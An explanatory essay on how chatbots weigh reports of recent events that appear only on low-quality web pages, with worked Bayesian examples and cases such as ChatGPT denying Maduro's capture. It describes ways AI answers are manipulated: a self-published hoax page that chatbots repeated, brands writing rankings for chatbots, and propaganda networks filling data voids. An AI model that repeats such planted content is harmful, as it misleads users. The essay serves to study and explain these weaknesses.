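# How language models should judge reports of recent events that appear only on low-quality web pages

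## What is the problem?

The training of a chatbot's underlying language model ended months or years ago, so it doesn't cover recent events. The chatbot can search the web for them, but it may find only promotional posts, copied articles, or mass-produced machine-generated text, with little sign that anyone checked it. These low-quality pages contain both true news and inventions. A model that accepts everything on them will spread hoaxes, while one that rejects everything will tell people that real events did not happen. In the first two months of 2026, widely used chatbots spread a hoax and denied a real event.

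### Two errors

Early on Saturday 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela, and within hours President Donald Trump announced that American forces had captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Fortune (2026) reported the news the same day. Shortly before 9 am Eastern time, the magazine Wired asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces two of the replies at length. OpenAI's ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", added that Maduro was still in power, and attributed the question to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, a search product whose maker advertises real-time answers, replied that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records".

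The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote the same day, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, that the other two chatbots, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, did not make the mistake. He also pointed out that reputable organisations had already published accurate reports when Wired asked its question. No model had been trained on text from that morning, so a correct answer had to come from a search.

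Old training data explains only part of the failure. The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a training cutoff of September 2024. But when the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, repeated the question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, and CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) concludes that only the software's choice about whether to search had changed. Marcus had seen the error disappear within a couple of hours and thought it had been patched. Perplexity's spokesman told Wired that the question had triggered a "likely fraud" flag and that the system had used less computation on it.

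Low-quality pages gave conflicting accounts of whether Maduro's capture had happened. A blog post, *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News* (2026), discussed Wired's test at length but treated the capture as a "fictional crisis". The Italian site AI-Radar got the central fact right but wrongly called ChatGPT a Meta model. Fake pictures also circulated. EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* traced some to Google's image tools, and PolitiFact found more, along with clips of celebrations that looked doctored. The capture was real, so anyone who inferred from the fakes that it hadn't happened would have been wrong.

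In February, language models made the opposite error. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, put a page on his personal website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He placed himself first and based the ranking on a nonexistent 2026 championship in South Dakota. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his account that, less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, the Gemini app, and AI Overviews (the machine-written summaries at the top of Google's search results) were repeating the ranking. Some of the answers noted that it might be a joke. Claude did not repeat the ranking, though Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* allows that Claude was either more discerning or just slower to pick up the page.

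According to Landymore's *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People*, the chatbots had no stored answer, so they searched the web and found Germain's page. They found little else because hardly anyone had ever searched for the subject or written about it. This explanation is more likely than the one in Schneier's title, which places the problem in training data, because the chatbots picked up the page so quickly.

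A single web page is not always enough to change a chatbot's answer. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recalls that Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival page naming herself as champion, but the chatbot she was targeting kept naming him. He suspects that his BBC article contributed, since it repeated the claim in order to expose it. He also describes more serious cases, in which chatbots repeated companies' promotional material about health products and personal finance.

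By the time Gizmodo tried the question, Google's summary stated that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating, and ChatGPT, after further prompting, traced the story to a single misleading or humorous source. PPC Land (2026) reports that on 15 May Google amended its documentation to make clear that its spam rules cover AI answers, and it now lists attempts to manipulate them as spam. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, the company describes this as a clarification of rules it already enforced. The companies made these changes after a famous hoax, so the changes show little about how the same systems treat an obscure one.

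ChatGPT made both errors within two months, so "gullible" and "sceptical" are poor labels for whole systems. More scepticism across the board would have improved the answer about hot dogs but not the one about Maduro. A rule against machine-written text would not have separated true reports from false ones either. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), the entry on the hoax in a public register of AI incidents, is labelled "AI generated", and its summary of what happened is accurate.

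### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. During training, a program feeds the model text as tokens (words or parts of words) and adjusts the weights to make the real continuation slightly more probable. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of training text. The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, OpenAI's own crawl of the web from about March 2013 to May 2026, and synthetic text from earlier models. OpenAI filtered this material for quality and safety, but the summary mentions no step that checks whether individual claims are true.

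Language models learn facts mainly through repetition in their training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts occur in the training text of OLMo, an open model, with how often the model recalled them. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance of correct recall was 0.93. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) tested this directly by planting invented facts in the training text of small models, with 360 million weights each. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which memory of planted facts built up through many tiny updates and faded unless the text appeared again.

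The relation between how often a fact occurs in training data and whether a model learns it has exceptions. *LMEnt* (2025) recorded models forgetting some facts that occur more than a thousand times and learning some that occur ten times or fewer. Still, what matters here is how often a statement occurs, whether or not it is true. The models learned the planted facts even though they were false.

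A model's **knowledge cutoff** is the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. Cutoffs exist because training takes weeks or months of expensive computing, so companies train in batches and release the result, according to the technology magazine Stuff. The date is not exact. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026, but according to the company's training summary, the web crawl ran into May and some data dates from as late as August. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page defines a "reliable" cutoff as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and lists it separately from the date of the last training data. A model probably knows less about events from the weeks just before the crawl ended, because people go on writing about an event for years and the crawl caught only the earliest coverage. Some models in use are also much older.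 The same Anthropic page, from September 2026, lists Claude Haiku 4.5 with a cutoff of February 2025.

**Retrieval** is the usual remedy. The software turns the user's question into a search, fetches some of the resulting pages, and adds their text to the model's input alongside the question. The model then answers from this combined input, with no change to its weights. Because searching takes time and costs money, platforms use automatic routing to decide which questions to search for. CJR notes that the companies do not disclose how the routing works.

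"Belief" here means something a model's answers present as true, whatever goes on inside the model. A belief stored in the weights and one taken from a page in the input can produce the same sentence, but they respond to evidence differently. A retrieved page usually comes with an address, and often a date and an author, which the model can take into account. Training combines millions of pages into one set of weights and generally leaves no usable record of which page a belief came from. The amount of text needed also differs. The small models in the planting experiment needed hundreds of exposures to learn an invented fact reliably, whereas a single page in the input was enough for a model to call Germain a champion.

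A false belief from a page is gone once the page is out of the input, but a false or outdated belief in the weights can return in any conversation until the developer retrains the model or supplies a correction in the input each time. Anthropic supplies such a correction in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the text it places ahead of conversations with that model. The version of 9 November includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two newer models on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026, so its information about the suspension comes only from the notice. The notice also states that, if a user asks, Claude "doesn't deny the suspension happened", so Anthropic evidently did not expect stating the facts to be enough.

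### Credence and calibration

A **credence** is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A single credence can be judged only roughly by the outcome, because a claim that deserved 0.8 will still turn out false one time in five. It is easier to judge many credences together by their **calibration**, which is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. For example, about 70% of the claims that a calibrated forecaster gives 0.7 are true.

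The ten claims below are invented. In this example, each appeared only on low-quality pages, a forecaster estimated the probability that each was true, and we later learned which ones were.

| Claim | Stated credence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| A mayor has resigned | 0.8 | Yes |
| A ferry line has closed | 0.8 | Yes |
| A football club has sacked its coach | 0.8 | No |
| A retailer has filed for bankruptcy | 0.8 | Yes |
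| A museum has reopened | 0.8 | Yes |
| A start-up has cured baldness | 0.2 | No |
| A singer has bought an island | 0.2 | No |
| A phone maker has recalled its newest model | 0.2 | Yes |
| A diet drink has won a state medal | 0.2 | No |
| A bank has abolished all its fees | 0.2 | No |

Four of the five claims at 0.8 are true (80%), and one of the five at 0.2 is true (20%). The forecaster is calibrated on this set, even though the coach kept his job and the phone recall was real.

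Five of the ten claims are false, so somebody who assigns 1.0 to every claim and somebody who assigns 0 to every claim will each be certain and wrong five times. Credulity and denial therefore do equally badly on this list. A forecaster who assigns 0.5 to every claim is perfectly calibrated, since half the claims are true, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to believe the claim about the ferry or the one about the baldness cure. Good credences have to be calibrated and also have to separate likely claims from unlikely ones.

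Ten claims can illustrate calibration but are far too few to test it. If five independent claims each have a 0.8 probability of being true, exactly four will turn out true only about 41% of the time (5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2). Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would therefore miss the exact match shown in the table more often than not.

### The question

In these terms, "That didn't happen" expresses a credence close to 0, and a flat statement that Germain leads the field expresses one close to 1. Before any search, some doubt about the capture was reasonable because the United States very rarely seizes a foreign head of state, but a model with a cutoff more than a year old should not have been nearly certain that it hadn't happened. The evidence for the hot dog claim was one self-published ranking that put its own author first, so the answers that mentioned a possible joke were closer to the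 credence it could support.

These two cases are easier than most. Any chatbot that searched could find good reports of Maduro's capture, and the championship was harmless and a little absurd. More often, the claim is plausible and of some consequence, and a search finds only three or four poor pages. How much credence should a model give such a claim, and how should it express that credence?

A model can get the first part right and the second wrong. Perplexity's reply in January said defensibly that Maduro was president "as of late 2025", and CJR grants that this was technically accurate. The harm came from the surrounding wording, which suggested that somebody had misled the user when the system's own information was limited. Anthropic's instructions to Claude Opus 5 guard against that by telling the model, when it has no search, to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after May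 2026 that it cannot verify. This is a sensible rule for a model with no evidence beyond the user's word. But once a search has returned even one poor page, the model has some evidence, and under a rule that requires the same reply about the mayor and the baldness cure, it ignores that evidence.

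## What kinds of low-quality page report recent events, and how common are they?

The value of a low-quality page as evidence depends on who made it and what they could know. A ferry company's notice that it has closed a route and a start-up's announcement that it has cured baldness are both promotional pages, but the ferry company is very unlikely to be wrong about its own routes. A search for a recent event may also return copied stories, machine-written articles from content farms, and sites posing as local newspapers. Some pages belong to more than one of these groups.

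### Four kinds of page

An organisation writes a promotional page, such as a press release, or pays an agency to write one, to sell something or win support. A press release is good evidence that a company said something, and usually good evidence of what the company itself decides, such as a price, a launch date or a new chief executive. It is much weaker evidence that the product works or is better than its rivals, because nobody outside the company has checked.

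Some promoters now write for chatbots, a practice marketers call "generative engine optimization". *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) mentions brands that publish machine-written "best of" lists with themselves in first place, using Germain's hot dog trick for actual marketing. *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, an October column in Columbia Journalism Review, describes a much larger effort. The website of a supposed American think tank published about a hundred reports, totaling more than half a million words, in nine days. A researcher cited in the column says that an advertising firm built the site and that the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. Unlike readers of an ordinary press release, the site's readers could not learn who was behind it.

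Copied pages republish somebody else's story, either whole or reworded by a program. A faithful copy is as accurate as the original but adds no further checking, and it may lack the original's date, links and any later correction. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes the Pravda network, about 150 sites run from Moscow that publish tens of thousands of articles a week. The network writes nothing original and republishes falsehoods from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Rewording can also make old news look new. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) describes a reporter who appears to have republished stories from 2021 as machine-assisted "updates" in 2025. The date on a copied page is therefore poor evidence of when something happened.

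Content farms publish machine-written articles in bulk, with little or no human checking. Many depend on programmatic advertising, in which software places the ads and well-known brands often pay for them unknowingly. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, keeps a list of these farms with Pangram Labs, which makes a detector of machine-written text. The detector flags sites and human analysts then remove the false alarms, as The Decoder explains in *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues report in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* that the list held 3,006 sites on 17 March 2026. It had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month, according to The Decoder. The list is probably far from complete. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, profiles a man who has identified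 more than 15,000 in French alone, though perhaps by a looser definition.

An article from a content farm is often right about the general subject, because its text usually derives from real reports. It is least reliable on details that a language model can make up fluently. Russell and colleagues found that the typical errors in machine-written news were invented quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events. A site that used to be reliable may also have changed. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) report in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that Brown Brothers Media bought failing news sites and filled them with machine-written text. The company halted publication in September after their investigation, at least temporarily.

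Some low-quality pages come from sites that pose as local newspapers. Some of these sites exist to spread false stories, such as the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post", two Russian propaganda fronts that Sadeghi lists. Others are one-sided. Shortly before the November elections, Huo (2026) investigated a group of such sites for the American broadcaster NPR in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*. NPR could not find out who runs them. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, describes itself as reporting on southwest Michigan. All 16 of its stories are about one candidate for Congress, Sean McCann, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in the district cared about affordability, it put McCann first, credited him with the most detailed published plan, and cited the Beacon.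 The Beacon may well be accurate about what McCann has proposed, but a site that covers only one candidate cannot support a comparison with the others.

### How much new text is machine-written

Estimates of how much text is machine-written depend on detectors, programs that score a passage for patterns more common in the output of language models than in human writing. A detector can flag human text by mistake (a false positive) or miss machine text (a false negative). False positives matter most where machine text is rare. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) gives an example. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 websites are machine-written and a detector finds them all, but also flags 1% of the other 950. It then flags nine or ten human-written sites, so about one in six flagged sites is a false positive.

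The newest estimate is that about half of new English-language articles online are mainly machine-written. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl. On average, the detectors classed 49.9% of the articles published in the first quarter of 2026 as mainly machine-written, and the share has stayed close to 50% since early 2025. To measure false positives, the researchers used articles from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which people almost certainly wrote. The detectors flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of them. To measure false negatives, the researchers had three recent models write 2,000 articles each, and the detectors missed between 0.07% and 2.0% on average. Those test articles were unedited, so the detectors may do worse on machine-written drafts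 that somebody has edited.

Newspapers contain much less machine-written text. Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram's detector labelled 5.2% of them machine-written and another 3.9% a mixture, for a total of 9.1%. The combined share was 1.7% at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Some of the researchers work for Pangram, which puts its own false-positive rate on news at 0.001%. An outside test they cite found a rate of 0.08%, and their own check on opinion articles from before ChatGPT found 0.10% (5 of 5,029). All of these rates are far too low to explain the 9.1% total.

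Agreement between detectors is a harder test. When the team ran a second commercial detector, GPTZero, on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled machine-written, it gave the same label to 392. The team attributes most of the disagreement to mixed articles, which the two products treat differently. Detectors can also mistake formulaic text for machine writing. *Echoes of Automation* (2025), an earlier study of local news, reports that some of the flagged items from broadcasters looked like templates for weather forecasts and subscription offers. One of the human-made sites that He and Govindan's method misclassified hosts the text of the Bible, which language models can predict easily because it appears so often in their training data.

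Estimates for the web as a whole vary more. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages collected in July 2026. The figure was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share in August at about 24% of pages across all languages and 32.8% of English-language pages.

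For English, one estimate is three times the other, although both teams sampled Common Crawl and used the same free detector. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, added a second detector for English, and corrected statistically for both kinds of error. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share the detector flagged. These differences probably explain much of the gap and are a good reason to treat any single figure as rough.

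The two teams agree on where machine text is concentrated. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .gov and .edu pages. It is also more common on sites that few others link to (27.5%) than on the best-connected ones (11.6%). News of a small event, such as a shop closing or a local club sacking its coach, is most likely to appear on those obscure sites.

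Search engines filter out some of this material. Graphite reports from a separate study that machine-written articles largely do not appear in Google and ChatGPT. Allaham and Diakopoulos found more of them, about 16% of the sources that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited in answer to 712 questions on politics, health and the environment. These were mostly general-knowledge questions, for which a search engine has plenty of established pages to choose from, so the share may be higher for an event that happened yesterday.

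### Machine-written does not mean false

Machine-written articles can be accurate, as when a model writes a correct match report from a correct table of football results, and people can invent events, such as a championship in South Dakota. To compare accuracy, Russell and colleagues manually reviewed 100 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled machine-written and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim, meaning a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the source material, in 41 of the articles labelled machine-written and 5 of those labelled human-written.

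That is a large difference, but human-written articles are far more numerous. If the two samples are typical, about 2.1% of all the newspaper articles were machine-written and contained a hallucinated claim (5.2% × 0.41), against about 4.5% that were human-written and contained one (90.9% × 0.05). Leaving mixed articles aside, people would have written about two thirds of the articles with a hallucinated claim. The 41% is the share of machine-written articles with at least one hallucinated claim, not the share about events that never happened. It could include an article that correctly reports a mayor's resignation but invents a quotation from the mayor.

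A broader study, *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), found no higher rate of false claims in months with more machine-written text. The researchers sampled newly published websites for each of 33 months up to May 2025, by which time about 35% were machine-written or machine-assisted. They had a model extract factual claims from the pages and paid 50 people to check them against established sources. The correlation between the amount of machine-written text and the rate of false claims was slightly negative (−0.19) and could easily have arisen by chance.

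This result is weaker evidence about recent news than it appears. The sample covers websites of every sort, and with only 33 monthly figures, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also counted a claim as an error only if a checker found reliable evidence against it. A checker who looked into an invented small-town council meeting would probably have found no evidence either way and marked it "not enough evidence", which would have left the error rate unchanged. The newspaper comparison is the better guide for news, and it gives reason to distrust a machine-written article's details more than its main point.

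### Why recent events are especially exposed

A **data void** is a search topic with few reliable pages, so poor ones fill the results. Researchers at Microsoft described the problem before chatbots made it worse, and Sadeghi gives an example. After Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih on 17 January 2025, Russian state media reported that the strike had killed a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen. The Danish military denied having any such instructor. Before the report, searches for the name had found only an obscure 19th-century Danish American immigrant. Afterward they returned the false story, and several chatbots repeated it as fact.

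Every unexpected event begins in a data void, because nobody has written about it yet. Reputable news organisations filled the void around Maduro's capture within hours, but they may take weeks to cover a small event, or never cover it. These voids are wider in smaller languages. Sadeghi cites tests in which chatbots were particularly prone to citing Pravda sites in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, where there are fewer reliable sources to cite instead.

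A model has thin coverage of the last weeks before its cutoff, and that coverage is also likely to be of poorer quality. A content farm can publish within minutes of an event, while interviews, corrections, court records, official statistics and encyclopedia entries follow over weeks and months. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Common Crawl takes a snapshot about once a month and probably under-represents sites behind paywalls.

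Many news publishers also ask AI companies not to fetch their pages, using a file called robots.txt that lists which automated programs, or crawlers, may do so. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on reputable news sites and misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites that had the file, 60.0% of the reputable ones asked at least one AI crawler not to fetch any pages, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. Reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and misinformation sites named fewer than one.

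The bans affect both training and retrieval. In May 2025, 52.5% of the reputable sites barred GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI, and 45.3% barred ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. But compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not check whether the crawlers obeyed or what ended up in any training set. They did test whether sites refused to send their home page to a program identifying itself as ClaudeBot, an Anthropic crawler. About a quarter of the sites in each group refused, so the groups differ mainly in what they request through robots.txt. To the extent that AI companies honour those requests, their models receive less text from reputable sites and as much as before from the other group.

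A model that is blocked from reading a story can still read a copy on another site. A reworded version on a content farm may then be the only account of a real event that a search returns.

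## How far should one report from a poor source move belief?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether one company has bought a rival, and the chatbot finds a single page online reporting the takeover, on a site that looks like a content farm. How much the page should change the chatbot's belief depends on how likely the takeover was before the chatbot read it, how likely such a site would be to report the takeover if it had happened, and how likely the site would be to report it if it hadn't.

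### Bayes' rule for a report

A claim's **prior** is the credence it deserves before the report is taken into account. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the prior for the takeover is 1%, and that a site of this kind would report the takeover with probability 0.5 if it had happened and 0.05 if it had not.

The page could have come about in two ways. In one, the takeover happened and the site reported it, which has probability P(event) × P(report | event), where the vertical bar means "given". In the other, there was no takeover and the site reported one anyway, which has probability P(no event) × P(report | no event). Once the page turns up, these are the only possibilities left, so the odds that the takeover is real are the first product divided by the second:

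posterior odds = prior odds × P(report | event) / P(report | no event)

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Under the odds form of Bayes' rule, the odds after a report (the posterior odds) equal the odds before it multiplied by the **likelihood ratio**, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

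In the example, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. The posterior odds are therefore 10 to 99, a credence of 10/109, or about 9%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 cases, 100 would be takeovers, and sites would report 50 of them. Sites would also report a takeover in 495 of the 9,900 cases without one. So 50 of the 545 reports, or about 9%, would be true.

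The page has made the takeover about nine times as probable, and it is still probably false. A chatbot that answers "yes" will usually be wrong, and one that answers "that didn't happen" will be wrong about one time in eleven. (The 9% also leaves out the silence of better sources, which is evidence too.)

An obscure publisher can provide good evidence even if it misses most events, because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. If a tiny trade newsletter has a 1 in 100 chance of reporting a given takeover that happened and a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting one that did not, its likelihood ratio is 100, ten times that of the content farm.

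### What the publisher stands to gain

P(report | no event) depends heavily on whether the publisher benefits from the claim. The table keeps the prior at 1% and P(report | event) at 0.5, and changes only who reports the takeover.

| Publisher of the report | P(report \| no event) | Likelihood ratio | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newsletter that promotes the target company's shares | 0.25 | 2 | 2% |
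| The content farm | 0.05 | 10 | 9% |
| A third company that also wanted to buy the target and admits that it lost | 0.005 | 100 | 50% |

A takeover usually raises the price of the target's shares, so the newsletter gains from the story whether or not it is true. The losing bidder gains nothing from announcing its own defeat, so it would have little reason to do so unless it had lost. Both pages are promotional, in that a company publishes them to serve its own interests, but the newsletter barely moves the credence, while the bidder's announcement brings it to even odds.

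The start-up would want to announce a baldness cure whether or not it had one, so the likelihood ratio for its announcement is only a little above 1. The ratio is higher for the closure notice because the ferry company would lose passengers if it posted a false one.

An admission is good evidence only if the party it embarrasses actually made it. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have a motive to fake a product recall announcement, and software can convincingly copy a company's website in minutes. The estimate of P(report | no event) has to include the chance of such a fake.

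### Where the prior comes from

An error in the prior can matter as much as an error about the source. The prior usually starts from a base rate, the frequency of the event among similar cases. For the takeover, that could be the share of competing companies of about this size that merge in a year. The choice of comparison group makes a large difference. If the two companies were already in advanced talks at the model's knowledge cutoff, the prior might be 50% instead of 1%, and a report from the same content farm would raise it to 91%.

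The prior also grows with the time since the cutoff. If 1% is right for a cutoff twelve months ago, the prior is about 2% after twenty-four months, and the page raises it to 17%. One month after the cutoff, the prior is under 0.1%, and the page raises it to less than 1%. If an event has the same probability m of happening each month, the probability that it has happened after t months is 1 − (1 − m)^t. An official with a 2% chance of leaving office each month has a 38% chance of being gone after two years, so a model whose cutoff was two years ago should not assume that the official is still in office.

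The user's question is also weak evidence. People ask about a takeover more often when one has happened, although rumours and hoaxes prompt questions too.

Estimating a prior for an event after the cutoff is a kind of forecasting, and language models have become good at forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests between professional forecasters and bots, which are programs that use language models to make predictions. Its spring 2026 contest included questions such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by 15 March. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus tells its own bots to state the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and a scenario for each answer before giving a probability. It also tells them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

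*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots in the summer contest by an average of 0.26 points per question. A gap that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute also concluded from its benchmark, ForecastBench, that models probably now match "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records.

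These results describe the best systems. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. Many of the bots search the news before they answer. A chatbot that does the same has to keep the page it is judging out of its prior, or it will count the page twice.

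So models can supply reasonable priors for questions like the one about the takeover. Contests with a few hundred questions are much weaker evidence that a forecaster's very small probabilities are accurate. If a forecaster assigns 1% to a hundred claims that deserve 0.1%, usually none will come true, but that result is also common when 1% is right. The difference matters here because the content farm's report raises a prior of 1% to 9% and a prior of 0.1% to only 1%.

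### Hume's argument and the lottery

Some priors seem too low for any ordinary report to overcome. The philosopher David Hume made the classic argument for this in his essay "Of Miracles" (1748). He wrote that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened.

Millican (2017), in *Hume's Maxim against Miracles*, turns this into a calculation. Let m be the probability of the event and f the probability that the witness is wrong, whether or not the event occurred. A true report of the event then has probability m(1 − f), and a false one has probability f(1 − m). The true report is more probable exactly when m is larger than f. On this reading, nobody should believe a report of an event less probable than a mistake by the witness.

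Earman (2000) argues in *Hume's Abject Failure* that Hume's maxim is almost empty because it only requires testimony to make a miracle more probable than not before anyone should believe it. Bayes' rule quantifies that requirement. A claim with a prior of 1% needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds, and a one-in-a-million claim needs a ratio of about a million.

In editions of his essay before 1768, Hume also made a stronger claim, that no testimony for a miracle could ever amount even to a probability. In later editions he claimed only that none ever had. Earman rejects the earlier claim, arguing that a theory of evidence must allow testimony to establish even a resurrection, while giving little credence to most actual reports of one. A chatbot that answers "That didn't happen" because an event is unprecedented makes the same mistake as the earlier Hume by treating a low prior as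 if no report could overcome it.

Richard Price, a contemporary of Hume, replied that people often and rightly accept very improbable facts on slight testimony. In a lottery with a million tickets, for example, each number has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and newspapers misprint numbers more often than that. Under the rule that m must exceed f, readers should disbelieve every lottery result a newspaper prints.

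Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814) gives the example of a witness who lies one time in ten and announces that 79 was the number drawn from an urn of 1,000 numbers. If the number was 79, the witness announces it with probability 0.9. If it was another number, the witness has to lie and also pick 79 at random from the 999 false answers, which has a combined probability of 0.1/999. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8,991. Prior odds of 1 to 999 become posterior odds of 9 to 1, a credence of 90%, which equals the witness's general rate of telling the truth.

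In another of Laplace's examples, the urn holds 999 black balls and one white ball, and the same witness says that somebody drew the white one. The prior is again one in 1,000. But a witness who lies about a black ball can only say it was white, so the likelihood ratio is just 9. The credence that the ball was white is 9/1008, or less than 1%.

Laplace also considers a witness who has an interest in reporting that 79 was drawn from the numbered urn, perhaps because of a bet. When lying, this witness names 79 one time in nine. The likelihood ratio is then 81 instead of 8,991, so the credence that 79 was drawn is 7.5%.

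An improbable claim can therefore be credible if its exact content was unlikely to be invented. News that the mayor of a particular small town has resigned resembles the announcement of number 79, because someone making up a resignation could have picked any of thousands of towns. The baldness cure is closer to the white ball, because a start-up lying about its treatment would obviously claim that it works. Germain's hot dog ranking resembles the announcement by the witness with a bet, because an author inventing a champion for his own website is quite likely to choose himself.

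The lottery reply is easy to misapply to detailed reports. Suppose the page gives a price for the takeover, a date and the name of a law firm. That exact combination was improbable in advance, but someone inventing a takeover was just as unlikely to choose it. The two small probabilities cancel, and the credence stays near 9%. Details raise the credence only when they are more typical of real deals than of invented ones, and language models are good at inventing details typical of real deals.

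Mass production of articles also weakens the reply. Laplace's witness makes one announcement, whereas content farms publish thousands of articles. If 200 such sites each have a 1 in 4,000 chance of inventing this particular takeover, the chance that at least one of them has invented it is about 5%. A chatbot that searches for the takeover will find any page that has. It should therefore estimate both probabilities in Bayes' rule for the whole set of pages its search could have returned. If it uses 1 in 4,000 for P(report | no event), it will give the page far too much weight.

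### How a claim changes trust in its source

The calculations so far treat the source's reliability as fixed, but a claim is also evidence about whoever makes it. Someone who announces that the Earth is flat becomes less believable on other subjects. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a simple model of this in 2003. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares it with a later model by Erik Olsson.

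In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable source always gives the right answer. An unreliable source answers at random and makes the claim with probability a, whatever the truth. Let h be the prior for the claim and r the prior probability that the source is reliable. Then:

likelihood ratio = (r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a)

new odds that the source is reliable = old odds × h/a

The second formula follows from Bayes' rule. A reliable source makes the claim only if it is true, which has probability h, and an unreliable source makes it with probability a. The claim therefore lowers trust in its source when h is less than a. Merdes and colleagues assume by default that a is one half, so any claim with a prior probability below 50% lowers trust. An announcement that number 79 has come up leaves trust unchanged, because its prior probability is one in 1,000 and an unreliable source choosing at random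 would also name 79 one time in 1,000.

In this model, an r of 0.45 and an a of 1/11 give the probabilities in the takeover example, 0.5 and 0.05. After the report, the probability that the site is reliable falls from 45% to about 8%. If the site then makes an unrelated claim of the same kind, the likelihood ratio for that claim is about 2, down from 10.

A chatbot that trusts the site less because of the report should not then lower its credence in the takeover again. If it decided that the site was probably unreliable and recalculated with a ratio of 2, its credence would fall to 2%. That would count the claim's implausibility twice, because the 9% already accounts for it. Earman finds a similar double deduction in Hume, who subtracts a miracle's improbability from the force of testimony that has already outweighed that improbability.

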